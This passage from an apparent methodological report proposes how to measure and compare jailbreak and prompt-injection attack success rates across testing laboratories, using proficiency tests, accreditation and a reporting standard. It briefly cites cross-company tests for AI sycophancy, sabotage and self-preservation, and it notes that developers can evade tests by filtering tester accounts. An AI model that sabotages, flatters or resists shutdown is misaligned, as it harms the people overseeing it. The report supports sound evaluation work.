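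The exercise also shows why agent tests need repeats. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for model E and 57% for model F), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty in the overall rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Readers also need the raw results, because the written findings contradict each other. According to the analysis, higher temperatures hurt model E's performance but not model F's, while according to the list of key findings, the reverse is true.

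### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. All six models are now old. The companies used simulated scenarios to look for sycophancy, sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and cooperation with misuse.

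The companies' broad conclusions can be compared. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Because the two competitors used different tests, their agreement is some evidence that the finding does not depend on one company's methods.

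The agreement is weaker for individual models. VentureBeat lists o4-mini among the models that resist jailbreaks. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more willing to help with misuse, and describes o3 as the most robust. Both accounts could be right, since a misuse test may count how often the model helps when asked without a jailbreak.

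The companies' rates are not comparable in the same way, because each company used its own tests. A difference between the rates could come from the tests or from how each company ran them.

The companies could also have both run one fixed set of attack prompts on all six models, using the same judge and model settings. That would have given six differences between the companies' results, one for each model. If Anthropic's rates were 5 points higher for every model, that would be a general laboratory effect. If each company got lower rates for its own models than its competitor did, that would be an interaction, perhaps because each company knows better how to run its own models. Two laboratories are too few to estimate the variance between laboratories in general usefully, since the upper end of the 95% interval for the standard deviation would be about 32 times the estimate. But the test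 would show whether these two companies' results are interchangeable.

### Nothing closer in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by the Network up to October 2026, but their search did not cover tests by companies or by pairs of institutes. In their best-known joint work, which dates from before 2026, the US and UK institutes attacked an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did so in one combined effort, so there are no separate results to compare between laboratories. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Network's recent work includes guidance on making evaluations comparable, for example in model settings and scoring criteria.

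The institutes could fill the gap with methods they already use. They could repeat the cybersecurity baseline with a fixed set of prompt injections, have at least eight laboratories each run it twice on frozen open models, and publish every laboratory's result for each task. The 38 injection tasks from the third exercise would be too few. At an ASR of 50%, chance alone could give a single run's result a standard deviation of up to 8 percentage points, enough to hide a laboratory effect of the size assumed in the earlier examples.

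## Test the laboratories and write the standard

A joint study estimates how much attack success rates (ASRs) vary between laboratories in general. Someone who pays a single laboratory for a test also wants to know whether to trust that laboratory's results. A proficiency test can help by scoring the laboratory's result on a common item against an assigned value. ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for organisers of these tests, and its companion, ISO 13528, covers the detailed statistics. There does not seem to be a proficiency test for ASRs yet, so what follows is a proposal.

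### Score one laboratory

The organiser needs an assigned value first. ISO/IEC list five common sources:

- the way the organiser made the item, such as the weight of lead dissolved in a tank
- a certified reference material
- the result of one reference laboratory
- the consensus of expert laboratories
- the consensus of the participants themselves

The organiser also sets an allowed standard deviation, σ. It can come from expert judgement about how accurate the results need to be, from earlier rounds, from a study of the method's precision, or from the spread of results in the same round. The basic score is then

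z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unacceptable and calls for action.

In the invented study, laboratory 5 measured a rate of 34% for model A, and the median of the six laboratories was 23%. One extreme laboratory affects the median less than the mean. Suppose the organiser decided before the round to allow a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Laboratory 5 then scores (0.34 − 0.23)/0.05 = 2.2, which is a warning and not a failure. The other five score between −1.0 and 0.4.

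One warning is weak evidence that a laboratory isn't competent. Even if all six laboratories were competent and their results really had a standard deviation of 5 points, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one got a warning or worse. Warnings in two successive rounds would be much stronger evidence, since a competent laboratory would get them only about 0.2% of the time.

The z score also treats the median as exact, although it comes from only six results. The z′ score allows for this by adding the assigned value's standard uncertainty, u:

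z′ = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / √(σ² + u²)

ISO/IEC advise organisers to take u into account when it exceeds 0.3σ, which is 1.5 points here. The uncertainty of the median of n normally distributed results is roughly 1.25 times their standard deviation divided by √n. That is 1.25 × 0.055/√6, or about 2.8 points, so laboratory 5's z′ is 1.9 and it no longer gets a warning. With the same spread, bringing u below 1.5 points would take about 21 laboratories.

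A third score, E_n, tests whether a laboratory's margin of error is realistic. It divides the same difference by √(U²_lab + U²_ref), where U_lab is the 95% margin of the laboratory's result and U_ref is that of the assigned value. A score above 1 or below −1 is unacceptable. Suppose expert laboratories have independently certified model A at 23% ± 3 points. If laboratory 5 bases its margin only on its 200 goals, it will state about ±6.6 points and score 1.5. If it also allows for the usual variation between laboratories, it will state ±11 points and score 0.96.

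| Score for laboratory 5 | Choice behind it | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | σ of 5 points, fixed in advance | 2.2 | Warning |
| z′ | The same σ, plus the median's uncertainty | 1.9 | Acceptable |
| z | σ from the same round, by a method that resists outliers | 3.7 | Unacceptable |
| E_n | Margin from the number of goals only | 1.5 | Unacceptable |
| E_n | Margin that includes variation between laboratories | 0.96 | Acceptable |

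The third row uses a σ of 3 points, calculated from the median distance between the results and their median. All five verdicts concern the same 34%, so the organiser has to choose the score and σ before seeing any results. Basing σ on the accuracy that readers need is better than basing it on the spread in the round, which would let laboratories pass more easily whenever they all did badly. E_n should accompany z and not replace it, because a laboratory can always pass E_n by stating a very wide margin.

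A fixed σ in percentage points is too lenient for secure models. A laboratory that reported 10% where the assigned value was 2% would score 1.6 and pass, despite a fivefold error. An equivalent σ set in terms of odds would be about half a point at 2%, which is smaller than the 1-point standard deviation that chance alone can produce with 200 goals. Models with rates between about 20% and 80% are therefore better test items.

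### When the consensus is wrong

The scores depend on the assigned value, which can be wrong when it is a consensus of the laboratories. In an earlier example, attacks actually succeeded on 12% of goals, but all six laboratories used a judge whose false alarms doubled the rate for model A. Suppose a seventh laboratory has people check every response and reports 12%. It scores −2.2 against the others' median of 23%, as large a warning as laboratory 5 gets, even though it is the only laboratory with the right answer.

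Weak attacks cause a similar problem if laboratories choose their own. Suppose five laboratories use an old attack and each reach 10 of 200 goals, while a sixth adapts its attack to the model and reaches 120. With a σ of 5 points, the sixth scores 11 and fails, although it was the only one to find most of the model's weaknesses.

We therefore suggest scoring attack skill in a way that never penalises a confirmed success. Experts check all the claimed successes, and each laboratory's score is the percentage it reached of the goals that at least one laboratory was confirmed to have reached. If the six laboratories together reached 125 goals, the sixth scores 96% and the others score 8% each. The score still doesn't account for weaknesses that all the laboratories missed.

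**Items with known values.** ISO/IEC describe partial-process schemes, which test only part of a laboratory's work, for example by asking all participants to process the same data. An organiser could send out stored responses with certified labels, including 200 real failures in model A's wordy style. The faulty judge would flag about 30 of these and miss about 170. If the organiser allowed no more than 10 misses, all six laboratories would fail, even though they agreed with one another.

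To test the attack stage, a producer could train a model to comply with a known list of goals under one type of attack, then freeze the model. A laboratory that ran this attack and reached none of the goals would know that its procedure was faulty. But a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

**Blind duplicates.** A laboratory may take more care over a proficiency test than over its routine work. In a blind test, it cannot tell the test item from a customer's ordinary sample, but ISO/IEC warn that such tests can be difficult to organise. One option is to hide the same 100 responses in two ordinary batches. If the laboratory judges 20 of them to be successful attacks in one batch and 30 in the other, its judging is inconsistent. Laboratories might recognise exact copies, so the organiser could instead use a split-level design,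 with two slightly different items, such as two versions of a frozen model with attack success rates of 20% and 24%. Blind duplicates reveal inconsistency and special treatment, but not a mistake that the laboratory makes every time.

**Expert adjudication.** Experts can label the responses on which laboratories disagree, without seeing the laboratories' verdicts. They also need to label a random sample of the responses on which all the laboratories agreed, to find errors that every laboratory made. For yes-or-no items, ISO/IEC let organisers require a minimum level of agreement among the experts, such as 80%, for a consensus. It would be unfair to score laboratories on responses without a consensus, but the organiser should publish how many there are. If there are many, the written criterion for success is probably unclear.

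Proficiency testing needs valid methods, suitable items and enough participants. ISO/IEC acknowledge that new fields may lack these, and suggest pilot rounds without scores or comparisons between a few laboratories, often only two. AI security testing is probably such a field, so the first rounds should give each laboratory its results confidentially, without a pass or fail.

### How accreditation uses the scores

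Accreditation is a formal decision by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Testing laboratories usually seek it under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. Proficiency tests are the most common way to do this.

Accreditation bodies consider a laboratory's scores over time, its records, its staff's qualifications and an assessor's visits. After a poor score, they expect the laboratory to find the cause, correct it and check whether it affected customers' results. A single failure does not usually end an accreditation, but a laboratory that fails repeatedly or does not investigate a failure may have its accreditation for that test suspended.

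The investigation of laboratory 5 would consist of the exchange of judges, responses and prompts described earlier. The z score alone would not identify the lenient judge or the stronger attack prompts found in that exchange.

Accreditation covers only specified tests, so a laboratory accredited for conventional software security would need a separate assessment for measuring ASRs. Accreditation also does not guarantee that the method measures anything useful. Six accredited laboratories could follow a protocol with a weak attack and agree closely on a misleadingly low ASR.

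The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has approved a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The group is to write guidance, numbered ISO/IEC 42007, for schemes that assess AI systems. Such schemes would need competent laboratories, but the project's title refers only to assessing systems.

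### What every report should record

Readers need a record of what the laboratory did, and current reports of AI tests rarely provide one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly from benchmarks of ability. It checked whether the results were reported with two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum response length, and with three further items for tests of agents. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

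Some of the missing details may be in the original reports, since the team drew partly on leaderboards and automatic conversion. But for 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers' entries contained none.

Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported on the same metric, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold does not allow for chance, and the share was only 7.2% by a broader count of pairs, so the study is weak evidence of how often laboratories really disagree. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders could not find out why the reported results differed.

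The table shows a proposed minimum record for a comparative security test. The last column gives an example based on the invented study of models A and B, with the missing details filled in.

| Field | What to state | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Success criterion, population of goals, conditions and counting rule | Probability that one response gives instructions forbidden by section 2 of policy S, for a goal on list G |
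| Goals | Number, source, version and checks | 200 goals, list G version 1; two people checked each against the criterion |
| Attack | Code or prompt version, attacker's access, model used for development | Fixed prompt set P version 2; finished text only; developed on a frozen model outside the test |
| Budget | Calls to the target, retries and stopping rule | One call per goal; retries only after technical failures |
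| Models | Full ID, provider, settings, safeguards, test dates | A-0914 and B-0820 from their developers; temperature 1; standard safeguards on; 5–9 October 2026; no change in daily controls |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and error rates for each model | Judge J version 4; people labelled 300 random responses per model. A: caught 63 of 70 successes, wrongly flagged 9 of 230 failures. B: caught 40 of 45, wrongly flagged 8 of 255 |
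| Raw counts | Successes, attempts and missing results for each laboratory | A: 36, 44, 50, 42, 68, 48. B: 26, 20, 38, 34, 44, 30. Each out of 200; none missing |
| No-attack rate | Same goals, budget and judge | A: 3%. B: 2% |
| Repeats | Number of full runs and their spread | Laboratory 2 ran each test ten times; standard deviation 1.5 points for each model |
| Variation between laboratories | Reproducibility standard deviation and limit | A: 5.5 points, limit 15. B: 4.3 points, limit 12 |
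| Rates | Observed and corrected for the judge's errors | A: 24% observed, 23% corrected. B: 16% observed, 15% corrected |
| Difference | Estimate and 95% interval | 8 points observed (4 to 12); 8 points corrected (3 to 14) |
| Exceptions | Warnings, departures from the protocol, and results without them | Laboratory 5 had z = 2.2 for A. Without it, the observed difference is 7 points (3 to 11) |
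| Claim | Only what the interval supports | B is more robust than A against prompt set P with one call per goal |

The corrected interval is wider because the judge's error rates come from limited samples of human labels. The claim still holds after the correction and the removal of laboratory 5, but it does not cover adaptive attacks, prompt injection or an attacker who makes 100 calls.

The record should also come with the response-by-response file described earlier, so that other laboratories can recalculate the rates. If the prompts or responses are dangerous, the laboratory can replace them with hashes in the file and keep the text under controlled access.

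Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier documentation schemes made people enter the same information repeatedly and never became widespread. Their own system therefore makes every field optional and extracts most of the content automatically. Optional fields seem too weak for comparative claims, because the missing detail may be the one that explains the difference. If the fields were required, test software could still fill in the settings, dates, model IDs and counts, and the laboratory's staff would mainly have to enter the measurand, the judge's error rates and the exceptions.

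### Set a limit and a rule for claims

Besides the record, we propose that the standard require a reproducibility limit for each protocol, estimated from a joint study like the one described earlier. Until a protocol has had such a study, laboratories using it should report that the variation between laboratories is unknown and should not compare their rates with another laboratory's.

The standard can condense the six rules proposed earlier into one rule for claims. A report may call one model more robust than another only if the same laboratories tested both in the same few days and the 95% interval for the difference, corrected for the judge's errors, excludes zero.

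The reproducibility limit depends mainly on the protocol, so each new model would not need its own study with eight laboratories. Such a requirement would make the standard useless, because developers replace models faster than a joint study can finish. Instead, laboratories could spend several months estimating the limit on frozen models, then test each new model within days and apply the existing limit.

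That assumes laboratories will differ about as much on new models as on the frozen ones, which may be wrong. To check, a different pair of laboratories could test each new model. If the limit still holds, the two laboratories' results should differ by more than the limit for about one model in 20. Three such cases among ten models would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would be a good reason to repeat the joint study.

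Cost is a more serious objection for small laboratories, though human work may account for more of it than calls to the models. The specimen has only 6,000 attacked responses, including laboratory 2's repeats. If three people each label 300 responses from each of two models, their 1,800 verdicts would take 60 hours at two minutes each. Organising the laboratories, training their staff and resolving disagreements would take much longer.

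A laboratory with little money should probably test fewer models or attacks and keep the human labels, because a large test with an unchecked judge can give a precise but wrong answer. It could also start with a proficiency round on stored responses, which needs no calls to the tested models.

### Get permission and keep the test private

A provider's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. A laboratory that attacks a hosted model without permission could lose its account during a study, and in some countries it might face legal action. The organiser should obtain written permission that covers every laboratory, the types of attack, the dates and the right to publish unfavourable results. If a provider refuses, the organiser can report that the model is untested, but the refusal is not evidence that the model is secure or insecure.

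Access does not ensure useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem after major AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. A developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could apply stricter filters to them. As a safeguard, developers could permit testing over a general period, during which laboratories use ordinary accounts and reveal them only afterwards.

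The protocol also has to specify how to count the attempts left unmade when a provider suspends a laboratory's account. Suspension can be a real defence, since it would stop an attacker too. If the measurand includes the provider's account controls, the remaining attempts count as failed attacks. If it covers only the model and its filters, they count as missing results. Two laboratories that made different choices could report very different rates from almost identical tests.

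Developers may also tune their models to the test. Keeping the prompts private only partly prevents this, because a hosted model's provider sees them. An alternative is to test models on blind datasets in a closed environment, as NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme does (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme currently covers image analysis, not attacks. Its approach would be easy to use with open models, but a developer of a closed model would have to place a copy inside the environment, and some may refuse.

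### What existing guidance covers

None of the current documents described here combines an attack procedure with a limit on how much laboratories' results may differ, but several could supply parts of a standard.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results, so many of its practices would suit a test with a fixed set of attack prompts. It is voluntary, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A newer draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment on 24 November, concerns how much an AI system improves what people can do (uplift),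 which is different from resistance to attack.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the joint exercises, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on NIST's draft. It excludes tests of agents, the interpretation of results, and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

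Its advice on records is still close to what an attack test needs. Evaluators should keep full logs from the model and the judge, and record the model version, provider, code version, settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also validate the judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune a test and 20–30% for the reported result. With 200 goals, that would leave 40 to 60 for the reported result, and at an attack success rate of 24%, the standard deviation from chance alone could be about 6 percentage points. A comparative attack study should instead start by setting the number of goals for the reported result.

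The network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a good way to find a faulty installation. But if a laboratory looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer, its results will drift towards the developer's. The laboratory should apply the same checks to results that agree.

**The EU Code of Practice.** The European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI models has a chapter on safety and security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to this chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A reproducibility limit would make reproducibility easier to check, because a second laboratory could repeat the test and see whether the two results differed by more than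 the limit.

Two parts of **ISO/IEC 42119**, a series on testing AI, are relevant, and both were still in preparation in the latest listings. Part 7, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers red teaming and became a registered project in April 2025. It will give general guidance on planning attacks, carrying them out and documenting the findings for all types of AI system. The German standards body DIN also lists it as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

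Part 8 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which covers systems that generate text from prompts, is closer to a standard for comparative tests. It will contain requirements as well as guidance, and cover red teaming, documentation and the analysis of results. A working group has prepared a draft. Singapore proposed the standard, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. The committee was due to discuss it in April 2026, at a meeting that more than 35 national bodies were expected to attend.

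Neither part's published scope includes comparisons between laboratories, reproducibility limits or proficiency tests. The minimum record and the rule for claims would fit well in Part 8, since the committee is still working on its text. The reproducibility limits would fit better in a separate document for each protocol, so that laboratories could update them after every joint study without reopening the standard.
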